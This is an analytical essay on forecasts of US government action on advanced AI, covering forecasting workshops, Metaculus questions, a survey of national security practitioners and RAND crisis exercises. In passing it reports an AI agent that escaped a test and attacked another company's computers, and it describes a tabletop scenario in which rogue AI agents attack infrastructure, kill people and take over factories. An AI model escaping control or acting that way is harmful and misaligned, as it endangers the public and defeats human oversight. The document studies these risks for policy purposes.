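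Aldred doesn't report why the participants thought a reporting requirement unlikely. The idea wasn't obscure, since the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research group, recommended it to the White House in its *Response to the OSTP Request for Information National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*. Perhaps the participants assumed that Congress would have to act, which it rarely does quickly. Someone who knew that a president could demand the information under a 1950 law should have given a higher probability, even if they knew nothing about how AI models work. They should also have doubted that the rule would last, since one president can revoke another's order.

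### What counted as a warning shot

Aldred reports that the participants put the chance of US limits on the computing power used to train AI by 2025 at "30% versus 10%, if a moderate AI catastrophe occurs before then". He doesn't say whether the 10 percent is the overall chance or the chance without a catastrophe. It is more likely the chance without one, because most of the workshop's questions compared outcomes with and without some earlier event. The reason participants repeatedly gave was that a warning shot could win support for policies that had been too radical to pass.

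The workshop set a very low bar for a "moderate catastrophe". It meant a disaster, or a series of disasters within 30 days, that led a senior official from the US, Britain, France, Russia or China to publicly express concern. The official could be a head of state, a cabinet member or a national security adviser. The definition required no deaths and set no minimum cost. If criminals used cloned voices to rob thousands of pensioners and a British minister said she was worried, that might well qualify. With a bar this low, it isn't surprising that participants gave such an event an 80 percent chance by 2030. They gave only a 2 percent chance to a global catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity.

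The definition of "catastrophe" set such a low bar that tripling the chance of computing limits seems like a lot. The participants may have imagined something much worse than the definition required. People often respond to a vivid word like "catastrophe" instead of its technical definition.

The forecast is also partly circular, because officials' reactions help define the event that is supposed to make them react. A president who already wants to regulate AI will comment on accidents that another president would ignore, so "moderate catastrophes" will be more common under governments that were likely to act anyway. Some of the gap between 10 and 30 percent could therefore reflect the kind of government in office rather than the incident's effect. A better question would define the incident only by its damage, such as ten deaths or a billion dollars in losses.

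We can check roughly whether the forecasts fit together. If the chance of a moderate catastrophe by 2025 was *p*, the overall chance of limits was

0.3*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.1 + 0.2*p*.

The participants also gave limits on computing capacity a 15 percent chance by 2027. If this was the same policy, its chance by 2025 could be no higher than 15 percent, so *p* could be at most 25 percent. That is compatible with 80 percent by 2030 only if most of the danger lay after 2025. But limiting the computing power one training run may use differs from limiting how much a company may own, and different groups of five or six people may have answered the two questions.

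The US did not impose computing limits by 2025. If there was no moderate catastrophe, the 10 percent forecast scores 0.01 and the 30 percent forecast gets no score. If some incident did qualify, the 30 percent forecast scores 0.09. Neither result is strong evidence about whether warning shots work. The AI agent incidents of 2026 are a better test, although an incident can alarm officials only if they hear of it, and LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI left at least one unreported. The 2023 reporting rule came about without an AI disaster.

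### A stricter question in 2025

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, held its three-hour workshop online. Bill Anderson-Samways and Oscar Delaney, who wrote up the results in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, listed 82 candidates and invited 26. Eleven attended, six of them professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. The experts had worked at places such as the Defense Department, the CIA, a national laboratory and the public-sector divisions of two large AI companies.

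The workshops used the IDEA protocol ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate"). It is a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see one another's answers and then revise their own. Unlike the original Delphi, IDEA doesn't require the group to agree. After some training in forecasting, each participant privately entered a probability and the reasons for it. Participants then saw everyone else's answers under pseudonyms, looked at data on past technologies and discussed their disagreements. Finally, they gave revised answers, which the organizers averaged.

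Anderson-Samways and Delaney needed a definition of advanced AI for the question that someone could in principle test. They chose a system that makes leading research teams ten times as fast at improving AI algorithms, and called it *AIR-10*. An experimenter would test for it by randomly assigning some teams to work for ten weeks without any AI from after 2022 and others to work for one week with the new system. Judges who didn't know which team was which would then compare the quality of the research. If nobody runs this experiment, which is likely, a panel of experts would decide. They deliberately made the definition similar to that of Aschenbrenner, who expected AGI to produce a decade of progress in algorithms in less than a year.

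A project counted as government-led only if the US government both controlled its training and acquired the finished model. If the White House received daily reports on a company's training run and could halt it, but let the company finish and sell the model, the project wouldn't count because the government didn't acquire the model. A law requiring companies to hand over a copy of any model with military uses wouldn't be enough either, because the government wouldn't control the training. A project subject to both arrangements could count.

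Participants estimated the chance that a government-led project would build the first AIR-10, assuming it is built in the US by the end of 2035. The average was 34 percent overall, 28 percent among forecasters and 40 percent among policy experts. Because this forecast is conditional, someone who thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the first AIR-10 will be built in the US by then would, using their average, put the chance of the government building it at 0.6 × 0.34, or about 20 percent.

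The participants also gave 90 percent intervals, which averaged 11 to 61 percent. The organizers asked them to imagine a perfectly rational superforecaster with all the information anyone could gather, and to give a range that they were 90 percent sure would contain that forecaster's probability. The width of the range shows how far the participants thought better information could change their estimates.

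They divided the 34 percent among five routes.

| Route | What happens | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Consortium | The government coordinates two or more labs in one project | 14% |
| Private contractor | One company voluntarily signs a contract and does all the work | 9% |
| Government lab | One government lab does the work from start to finish | 4% |
| Nationalization | A company starts the work and one government lab finishes it | 4% |
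| Legal compulsion | The government forces one company to do the work | 3% |
| **Total** | | **34%** |

Four participants favored a consortium because the government wouldn't want to pick a winner among competing companies. Another pointed out that a consortium might need coordination but no public money. The consortium option also has the broadest definition, since any project with two or more labs counts. But two participants thought rival companies would find it hard to work together. Four thought government labs were too far behind in chips and talent to build AIR-10 first.

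The 4 percent covers only a government takeover during the final training run, so it isn't the overall chance that the US nationalizes an AI lab. A project taken over before the run would count as a government lab, and one taken over after it wouldn't count at all. Two participants thought a takeover after the run was more likely than one during it, since officials might not realize what a company was building until they saw the results.

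If a government-led project did build AIR-10, the participants gave a 46 percent chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control it, and 54 percent that a civilian department would. The policy experts put military or intelligence control at 53 percent, and the forecasters put it at 40 percent. Some of the experts came from the Defense Department and the CIA, so their higher figure perhaps fits Allison's argument that officials' views tend to reflect the agencies they work for. The participants thought that national security would be the main reason for such a project, and that the Defense Department had the money. But the Energy Department has more supercomputers, and military control could exclude the foreign researchers the labs depend on.

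### Why faster AI could make a government project less likely

Aschenbrenner thinks AGI will arrive soon and that the government will therefore take over. But four participants in the IAPS workshop argued that if AIR-10 arrives within a few years, a slow-moving government won't have a project ready in time. One of them added that officials might not notice AIR-10, because a tool that speeds up AI research is less alarming than one that helps build a biological weapon.

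Suppose the chance of a government-led project is 10 percent if AIR-10 arrives by 2028 and 50 percent if it arrives between 2029 and 2035. A person who thinks the two periods equally likely should say 30 percent. An engineer who has seen the latest models and gives the earlier period 80 percent should say

0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 18 percent.

Here the engineer's inside knowledge lowers the forecast, but it would raise the forecast of someone who shared Aschenbrenner's view of how Washington reacts. The workshop didn't settle which view of Washington is right. Aschenbrenner's claim is also easier to satisfy than the workshop's question. If the government started "some form" of AGI project in 2028 but a private company reached AIR-10 first, he could say he was right, while the workshop's question would resolve "no".

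### Thirty-five past innovations

During the workshop, the organizers showed participants data on 35 American innovations, including the computer and the atomic bomb. They had sorted the innovations into five reference classes and calculated how often a government-led project had produced those in each class.

| Reference class | Government-led | How AIR-10 resembles it |
|---|---|---|
| Very expensive projects (over 0.1% of US GDP) | 78% | It may cost a vast amount |
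| Ambitious goals in science and engineering | 63% | Serious researchers are trying to build it, and it is hard |
| Dual-use technologies, with both beneficial and harmful uses | 57% | It would have many of both |
| General-purpose technologies, useful across the economy | 40% | Most industries could use it |
| Past advances in AI | 23% | It is an advance in AI |

AIR-10 belongs in all five classes, and each seems a reasonable choice. Averaging the bottom two rows gives about 32 percent, close to the participants' answer, while averaging the top two gives about 71 percent. The organizers supplied a tool that let people weight the classes themselves. With equal weights it gave 59 percent, with an interval of 21 to 88. That is higher than the plain average of the five shares, 52 percent, because the tool estimates the effect of each feature by regression, then predicts the result for a technology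 that has all of them.

Each class is small. The 78 percent for very expensive projects would fit seven cases out of nine, and if so, changing the verdict on one would move the share by 11 points. The organizers also left out technologies that weren't developed solely in the US, including the Human Genome Project, although the American government launched and largely funded it.

Deciding who "led" a technology also takes judgment. The same difficulty arose in *Will the US government control the first AGI*, an earlier study that also looked for base rates. The Wright brothers built their airplane without government direction, but American manufacturers built warplanes to government orders during the Second World War, so the airplane could count as either a private or a government technology. The IAPS question is about who builds the *first* AIR-10, which suggests counting the Wright brothers.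 Someone worried about who will control powerful AI might care more about the warplanes.

One reason to give past AI extra weight is that AI companies have already spent huge sums of their own money on frontier models, while many of history's most expensive projects needed the government because no company would pay. AIR-10 would be expensive enough to belong with those projects, but the government would probably lead it only if private investors were unwilling to pay or the government pushed them aside. One participant doubted that the government would spend enough to compete with the companies.

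The past cases suggested much more military involvement than the participants expected. A simple average across the reference classes gives a 77 percent chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control a government-led project, compared with the participants' forecast of 46 percent. The organizers hadn't calculated this average before the workshop, so the participants didn't see it. Seeing it might have raised their forecasts, since eight of the eleven said the reference classes had led them to raise their main forecast.

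### Why discussion barely changed the answers

Everyone changed at least one forecast during the three hours, but the changes were small on average. Participants' initial answers to the main question predicted their final ones with an R² of 0.9, so people who started with higher forecasts than others mostly ended with higher ones. *R²* is the share of the variation in one set of numbers that a straight-line relationship with another set accounts for, and 1 means a perfect fit. It doesn't measure how far people moved, since R² would have been exactly 1 if everyone had raised their forecast by 20 points.

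Anderson-Samways and Delaney take the lack of agreement as a sign that the question is very hard, and warn readers not to rely on their own intuitions instead. That seems right, but the participants also had little to learn from each other about the main uncertainty. If one person thinks a government project is like building the atomic bomb and another thinks it's like buying software, another hour of talking won't give either of them new evidence. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament lasted four months and didn't bring participants' views much closer together.

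The policy experts were supposed to know things about Washington that the forecasters didn't. If they had facts that justified 40 percent instead of 28, they could have shared them, and the forecasters should then have raised their estimates. Either the experts' advantage was hard to put into words, the forecasters heard it and weren't convinced, or the experts had no advantage. People who have spent their careers in government may overestimate how much it can do, or they may know from experience how quickly it can move when it has to.

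The difference may not mean anything. There were only five experts, so if one of them had answered 60 points lower, their average would have matched the forecasters'. Only eleven of the 26 people invited took part, and they may have been more interested in a government project, and more inclined to believe in one, than the rest. The organizers got broadly similar results with three other statistical methods for combining the answers, but changing the method can't make up for such a small sample.

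Some participants did learn that they had been overconfident. Of the two with the lowest final forecasts, one widened their interval from 2 to 16 percent to 0 to 35 percent, and the other went from 0 to 25 percent to 1 to 40 percent. Other participants became more confident, so the average width of the intervals hardly changed.

A plain average may also be the wrong summary. With *a* = 2, the Good Judgment Project's extremizing formula would turn 34 percent into 21 percent. But there is less reason to use the formula here, because these participants had different answers and had just shared their evidence.

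### What the Metaculus crowd thinks

When the IAPS workshop took place, Metaculus users gave only a 13 percent chance that a government project would develop the first "transformative AI". By July 2025 they gave a government project 15 percent and a for-profit company 76 percent (Metaculus, *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?*, 2023). The percentages for all six kinds of developer added up to 106, so the forecasts weren't fully consistent.

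Unlike the IAPS question, the Metaculus question isn't limited to American developers or to the years before 2036, and it concerns transformative AI, a bigger step than AIR-10. These differences could push the probability either way. A Chinese government project would count on Metaculus, which should raise its figure. A government project is also more likely to build transformative AI than AIR-10 if several participants in the IAPS workshop were right that officials will care more about later and more powerful systems. Both points make it harder for definitions alone to explain the gap between 13 and 34 percent, unless the Metaculus users had in mind a narrower kind of "government project" than a consortium of private labs.

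The 2023 workshop participants' estimates fell in between. They gave for-profit companies a 70 percent chance of building the first transformative AI and divided the rest fairly evenly among nonprofit companies, government projects and nationalized companies, which implies roughly 20 percent for the last two together.

Some Metaculus questions about government control should resolve years before anyone can score the 34 percent forecast. Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025), which also covers individual projects, runs to the end of 2028. Its forecast rose from 20 percent in October 2025 to 23 percent by June 2026. Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power on the deployment* (2025) stood at 10 percent for a veto over frontier models before 2028, though only 18 people had answered. A veto alone would not meet the IAPS test, because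 the government could block a model without directing its training or owning a copy.

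## What 111 national security practitioners believe

Only five of the eleven people at the 2025 workshop were experts on American policy. In September 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, published the answers of 111 people, most of whom work or used to work on national security for the US government. IST asked when they expected very capable AI, how dangerous they thought it would be, and what their colleagues get wrong about it. The published results include no forecasts of what the government will do, so nobody can score the respondents on that. But predictions that officials will panic about AI, or ignore it, depend on assumptions about what such people believe, and we can use the survey to partly check those assumptions.

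### Who answered

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues sent 350 invitations through professional networks and asked respondents to suggest others. They collected answers from April 30 to July 15, 2026, and offered $150 for a completed questionnaire. Of the 111 respondents, 87 percent were serving or had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. They included retired generals, former under secretaries and former senior directors of the National Security Council staff.

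About 85 percent of the practitioners dealt with AI's risks and opportunities in their jobs, and 55 percent named technology or technology policy as a main area of expertise, compared with 35 percent for defense and 16 percent for intelligence. Senior officials who have never worked on AI may one day help decide how the government responds to it, but the sample probably included few of them.

In the foreword, IST's chief executive and a retired Air Force general wrote that they had chosen the sample size to avoid too much bias in either direction. A bigger sample reduces random error, but it doesn't correct for who gets an invitation or who replies. Suppose that 80 percent of the respondents hold some view, and only 40 percent of the 239 people who didn't complete the survey hold it. Among everyone invited, the share would be

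(0.8 × 111 + 0.4 × 239) / 350 ≈ 53 percent.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that their convenience sample probably overrepresents people who think AI is an important policy issue. The Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023, supported the survey. Under IST's rules, the authors decide the conclusions, but people who dislike the call for a pause may have been less willing to take part.

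### When they expect AGI, and whether people will control it

IST defined an AGI-like system as one with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. The median best guess for its arrival was 2032, with 63 percent of respondents guessing 2032 or earlier and 80 percent guessing 2035 or earlier. These percentages are shares of respondents, not probabilities, since someone whose best guess is 2035 may still think there's a good chance it won't arrive until 2050. The median date for the step from AGI to superintelligence was 2038, although 20 respondents thought it would never happen.

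Respondents were asked for the dates by which the event had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of happening. Nineteen people gave dates in an impossible order, such as a 10 percent date later than their 50 percent date. Two of them had reversed the list, so IST turned it around. For the other 17, IST kept only the middle date. About one in six respondents made this mistake, which an experienced forecaster would be unlikely to make, so many respondents probably had little practice with probabilities.

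Respondents disagreed much more about control. The median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33 percent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 percent. The median implies that most respondents thought this probably wouldn't happen, but Mariami Tkeshelashvili said at the launch event that they were "very confident" it would, according to *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro 2026).

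The published report doesn't define "outside human control". A permanent takeover would clearly count, but so might an AI agent that escapes from a test and attacks another company's computers. The public learned of such a case within days of the survey's close, so on the looser reading the event has already happened.

The answers about catastrophe suggest that many respondents had a fairly mild loss of control in mind. Asked for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, 26 percent said at least 10 percent, but most gave a lower figure, typically between 1 and 5 percent. Someone who says 33 percent for loss of control and 3 percent for catastrophe must think that at most about one loss of control in eleven would kill that many people.

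They also split evenly on whether reliable warning signs would come before an AGI-like system, with 39 percent confident and 39 percent skeptical. Several wrote that the government has no process for acting on a warning sign even if it recognizes one. This weakens forecasts that rely on a warning shot to prompt a government response, because an incident can frighten people who follow AI closely without making anyone responsible for responding.

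### Is the risk above what they would accept?

IST asked respondents for the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 and, separately, how much catastrophic risk society should accept in exchange for the benefits of leading in AI. Only 56 people gave concrete answers to both questions, and 61 percent of them put the risk at or above the highest level they thought society should accept. The percentages imply that about 25 people put the risk in a higher range than their limit, 9 in the same range, and 22 in a lower one.

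The 61 percent represents 34 people, fewer than a third of all respondents. Nine of them chose the same range for the risk they expect and the risk they would accept. Because the questions offered ranges instead of exact numbers, someone in this group could be below her limit and still be counted as "at or above" it. For example, if she puts the risk at 2 percent and would accept 4 percent, both answers fall between 1 and 5 percent, and IST counts her as "at or above". Without those nine, the figure drops to 45 percent.

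The limits varied widely. About 35 percent of respondents would accept less than a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, 12 percent would accept 20 percent or more, and 24 percent were too unsure to choose. Someone who sees a 2 percent risk and would accept half a percent is over their limit, and so is someone who sees 40 percent and would accept 20, but the two probably wouldn't support the same policy. The foreword changed the claim to "a majority of respondents", which the published numbers don't support.

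### Slow institutions and persuasive vendors

IST asked practitioners which gaps were most significant in defending against AI threats. Fifty-nine percent chose speed of response, the most common answer, ahead of laws and regulations (48 percent) and coordination between government and business (38 percent). Everyone saw the options in the same order, which may have led more people to choose those listed early, but the written answers are consistent with the ranking.

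When respondents described what their community understands least about AI, they most often mentioned the pace of change. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. Another said colleagues believed they had time to act, react and plan, but did all three slowly. Others described people only now starting conversations that specialists had held years before. In about a quarter of the answers on what holds back military use of AI, respondents blamed slow purchasing, and some complained that nobody in the Pentagon can risk a failed program.

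But 62 percent also worried that AI would speed up decisions beyond what human commanders can handle, ranking this among their top three military concerns. They wanted the government to be able to buy software in less than several years, without having to decide on a missile alert in less than several minutes. These goals may conflict, because getting AI tools to officers faster could speed up their decisions too.

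The other common complaint was about companies. Respondents wrote that senior officials lack the technical knowledge to judge AI for themselves, so they depend on the firms that sell it to tell them what it can do. Several feared that the firms would use this dependence to shape policy for their own profit. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Most Think Governance Is Failing* reports similar expectations. Of the experts surveyed, 75 percent expected actors other than states to gain leverage over the state, and almost 70 percent thought frontier labs would be the most powerful of these by 2035.

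Some of IST's respondents thought the industry was overselling its models. One wrote that AI companies "keep saying 'everything is possible'" while their models fail badly in national security work. Others accused companies of bending the definition of AGI to attract investment, or thought false but confident answers were a permanent flaw of language models. One respondent thought nobody should use AI for national security or intelligence decisions.

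An official could easily underestimate AI's progress and also fall for the marketing, by expecting too much from this year's model and too little from the one two years away. One respondent said leaders overrate what AI can do now and in the near future, and underrate how hard it is to build it into military equipment. Independent tests would help with both mistakes. Respondents thought the government lacked the ability to run them, even though the Commerce Department's testing center was already assessing models. The published answers don't show whether they considered the center too weak, too dependent on the companies' consent, or of no use to their own agencies.

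IST used language models to help sort more than 1,000 written answers into themes, and its staff then read the answers to check the result. But it gives counts for only a few themes, so we can't tell how common most of these opinions were or check its claim of "near-universal agreement" about the slow pace of adaptation. The respondents are also AI specialists, so when nearly all of them say that the security community doesn't understand AI, they presumably mean other people in it.

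Their distrust of vendors matters for Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast that the leading labs will merge into a government project. Several respondents thought a new Manhattan Project would make the government even more dependent on a few firms, so they wanted companies and agencies to share more information instead. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports that panelists at a meeting of about 80 people in the US Capitol in September 2025 were also skeptical of a traditional Manhattan Project. The Future of Life Institute supported both the survey and the meeting, and some of the same people may have taken part in both, so the two aren't fully independent. Opinions could also change quickly in a crisis, as Aschenbrenner expects.

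### What they want the government to do

Asked whether AI development should favor speed or safety, 38 percent of respondents chose a balance, 32 percent leaned toward safety and 29 percent toward speed. Only 10 percent wanted to prioritize systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous, which is roughly what several frontier developers are trying to build. This is probably the clearest difference between the respondents and the labs, but respondents who want the country to build narrower systems first may not want to forbid the others.

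The practitioners considered testing the most effective way to prevent a catastrophe. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues give the share who rated it effective as 79 percent in one place and 74 percent in another. International coordination ranked last, with 44 percent rating it effective. Yet 61 percent wanted the United States to seek arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, so some may want a treaty without expecting it to work very well. Their greatest diplomatic worry was the lack of international norms for military AI.

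| Proposed limit | Support |
|---|---|
| Only humans decide to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| AI does not autonomously run nuclear command and control | 89% |
| AI does not start military actions that could escalate between states | 70% |
| AI does not kill without human authorization | 56% |
| AI is not used for mass surveillance | 52% |

Support was lowest for limits on autonomous killing and mass surveillance. The Pentagon's contract talks with Anthropic had broken down over these issues a few months earlier.

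Practitioners who wanted AI regulated also disagreed about how to do it. Of the 42 people who answered the cybersecurity questions, 93 percent favored some regulatory standard for AI. Thirty-six percent preferred a mix of federal and industry-specific rules, 31 percent wanted only industry-specific rules, and 26 percent wanted mandatory federal rules across all industries. A forecaster who knew only about the broad support would still have to guess which of the three approaches would win, or whether the disagreement would prevent all of them.

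When asked about AI's greatest opportunity, most respondents who wrote about security wanted to use AI to prevent wars, while a minority saw the opportunity in American dominance. IST reports that opinions split along professional lines. That fits Graham Allison's view that officials' positions depend on their posts, but there are no figures by department to test this.

### Why another panel expects AGI 18 years later

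The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, and overlapped in time with IST's. The median AI expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The two surveys had quite different questions.

| | IST | Forecasting Research Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains | Beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of useful tasks |
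| Cost | No limit | At most five times the cost of human labor |
| Secret systems | Could count | Don't count, because the system must be for sale |
| Event to date | An AGI-like system emerges | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists |
| Condition | None | This happens before 2100 |
| Median | 2032 | 2050 |

A model that reasons as well as a typical professional in every field, but costs 20 times as much and never leaves the lab, might count as arriving in 2032 under IST's definition but wouldn't count under the other. The panel might also take a year or two to agree that a system had passed the test.

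The gap is larger than it looks because the last question is conditional. The median expert gave only an 80 percent chance that the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100, and the 2050 date assumes that it does. If we treat the medians as one person's forecast, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 percent. The same panel put the 75 percent point at 2065, or 60 percent without the condition, so AGI becomes as likely as not around 2057.

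Selection could also explain some of the difference. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* pointed out that people who think AGI is far away are less likely to make a career of AI safety. A Pentagon official who thinks AGI is far away would similarly have less reason to move into AI policy, or to spend 40 minutes answering IST's questions.

Definitions probably matter more. If an interest in AI pushed people toward early dates, the panel's AI experts should have given much earlier dates than its superforecasters, who forecast all kinds of subjects, but the experts gave slightly later ones. The panel also expects faster progress on narrower tests. The evaluation group METR measures the length of software tasks AI can complete, based on how long they would take a human expert. The median expert on the panel expected AI to succeed at eight-hour tasks 80 percent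 of the time by 2030, twenty years before the same group expected AGI. Even these forecasts may be too cautious, since the experts predicted 3.4 hours for the end of 2026 and METR had already measured just over three hours on May 8.

A better test would give half of the panel IST's definition and the other half the Forecasting Research Institute's. This shouldn't be hard to arrange, because two of the IST survey's four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues wrote that their respondents' dates are close to those of professional forecasters. They cited the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, and a Metaculus question about "weakly general" AI, but left out the panel's date.

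### What a White House adviser expected

In a March 2025 interview with Ezra Klein of the New York Times, Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, described what officials had believed. He thought transformative AI was likely before the end of the decade, according to Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*. He said Biden's team had been "building a foundation" for something that would arrive after they left office, a remark that readers discussed in the online forum thread *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*.

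Klein objected that the government had made everything voluntary and asked only for safety data, which didn't match the belief that the most important technology in history was two or three years away. This was a little unfair, since Biden's reporting rule for large training runs was compulsory. Buchanan answered that officials could consistently expect AGI without having "the 14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028, because they should understand what a policy will do before they adopt it. He made an exception for limits on chip exports, which he thought were worth having early because they gave more time to prepare. He also hoped that the AI Safety Institute would prepare whoever came next.

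Forum commenters were harsher. One argued that if the government really believed the labs, it would already have nationalized or banned them, and that even a 10 percent chance of superintelligence by 2028 would justify drastic action. The commenter concluded that officials must not have understood what they claimed to know. In comments on *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, others replied that Buchanan was describing an administration no longer in office, and that "the government" is too large and divided to know any one thing.

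How much the inaction tells us depends on how believers behave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone starts with a 50 percent chance that officials sincerely expected AGI soon, and thinks that officials who didn't expect it would take drastic action with 1 percent probability. If sincere believers would act 90 percent of the time, then seeing no action should lower the 50 percent to

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 9 percent.

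If they would act only 10 percent of the time, the estimate changes only slightly, to 48 percent. The commenter assumed something like the first case, but Buchanan's account supports the second. Officials may lack the legal power to act, expect to lose the fight with colleagues, or not know what would help. If so, the IST respondents' expectation of AGI by 2032 is weak evidence that the government will do anything dramatic by then.

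Buchanan's record is mixed. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* (2025), he said that in 2021 he already believed AI would matter for national security and that computing power would drive its progress, though he couldn't prove it to anyone. He turned out to be right, but this is his own later account of his views. His hopes for the institute also partly came true, since it still tests models under its new name, but the reporting rule didn't last.

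Two other critics objected to the interview's premise. In *Ezra Klein’s new take on AGI*, Gary Marcus, a longtime skeptic of the industry's claims, agreed that AGI will matter a lot when it comes, but thought Klein was too certain that it was close. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* takes the opposite view from the commenter who wanted nationalization. It argues that talk of AGI gives governments an excuse not to deal with the harm AI already does, and that both the Biden and Trump administrations used their powers to push American companies ahead. If so, government inaction would be a choice in the industry's favor, whatever officials believed about AGI.

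### How lab staff and foreign officials compare

The letter *Pacing the Frontier* is the closest thing to a mass statement of lab employees' views. It warns of a real risk that AI development will speed up beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, and asks the US government to support an international effort to pace development. A July 28 copy of the signatures (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) lists 1,134 people, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google.

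The letter's signatories share the security practitioners' concern about control, but they ask for international action, the kind of safeguard in which IST's respondents had the least confidence. The two groups may not actually disagree, since nobody asked the signatories how well they expected international action to work. The Forecasting Research Institute's earlier surveys are better evidence on how the groups compare, because a letter doesn't count the people who read it and declined to sign. In those surveys, a mixed group of industry staff gave much the same answers as policy specialists.

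At IST's launch event, Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security said that security practitioners seemed to agree more about AI's role in biological weapons than the people she knows who build biological AI models or have worked in a lab. According to Mauro, she said that 70 percent of respondents thought AI already makes such weapons meaningfully easier to develop, but the correct figure was 33 percent, and another 37 percent expected it within two or three years. Only 25 people answered that part of the survey, so the 33 percent are about eight people. Many respondents also said, as a lab scientist might, that designing a pathogen is much easier than growing, storing and spreading it.

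All of IST's respondents were based in the United States, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues caution against applying the results to other countries. A British official works in a country with its own AI testing institute but no company as large as OpenAI, and could easily worry less about capture by domestic firms and more about being cut off by American ones. Finding out would require asking officials in London, Brussels or Canberra the same questions, ideally with separate results for people still in office. IST doesn't separate current from former officials, although only those still in government can act on what they believe.

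## Crisis exercises with officials and with language models

The survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recorded what security practitioners believe about AI, but we can't infer from those beliefs what they would recommend in a crisis while colleagues argued for something else. Tabletop exercises, in which participants play officials facing an invented crisis, give slightly better evidence of this. The research organization RAND has run hundreds of them on advanced AI, according to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*. Other researchers have used language models in place of officials, since a model can play far more games than a busy official can.

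### How RAND's exercises work

In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe how RAND runs its "Day After AGI" exercises. For two hours, ten to sixteen people play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security decisions. A facilitator plays the national security adviser, and an expert briefs the group on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. Each player represents the interests of an assigned post but doesn't have to imitate anyone who has held it. The group discusses options that its fictional staff has drawn up and recommends a course of action to the president. In the second turn, the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and the group meets again.

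Notetakers record the discussion, and RAND's analysts then identify what the players needed to know, what abilities they wished the government had, and which plans they wished somebody had already written. In October 2025 Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per run if each run lasted two hours.

### Two Moonshots

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. In the first turn, US intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to pursue a $200 billion program to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company claims to have crossed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the federal government for direct support.

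The players had to decide whether to believe either claim, and they wanted a government that could check such claims itself. They also wanted to know what was holding the American companies back, how much time they had to act, and whether the first country to reach AGI would keep its lead.

The players often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulations, and they saw opportunities to give the labs sensitive or even classified data. They disagreed about China. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Players who worried most about falling behind wanted to slow China down or speed America up, while those who worried more about the dangers of AI itself were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing.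 Because the advice depended so much on what individual players believed about the technology, different players could easily have given different advice.

Leopold Aschenbrenner expects alarm about AGI to push the government into merging the leading labs. The players faced two very alarming reports, and the recommendations that Predd and colleagues highlight were mostly ways to help the companies. This is weak evidence against his forecast, because the company in the scenario asks for support. The players didn't have to decide what to do about a company that refused to cooperate, as Anthropic did in its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon. A government that gives a company money and classified data may also want control in return, which is roughly what happens in *AI 2027*.

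### Robot Insurgency

Smith and colleagues ran a scenario called Robot Insurgency four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. It opens with a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people have died in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through the world's networks and taking over factories, and they don't communicate with anyone.

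In the first turn, the players' advice depended on whom they suspected.

| Suspected attacker | Response players favored | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and preempt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop it from spreading | Essential partner |

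The players saw these responses as incompatible, since the United States could hardly mobilize against China while asking for its help. They therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that the attacker might have compromised. They also wanted to switch off the most dangerous machines, but they didn't know which ones those were and doubted the government could switch them off without the companies that build and run them.

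In the second turn, all four groups wanted to attack the rogue agents but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. All four groups also wanted a back channel to China for dealing with a rogue AI, and thought the two governments should set it up in advance.

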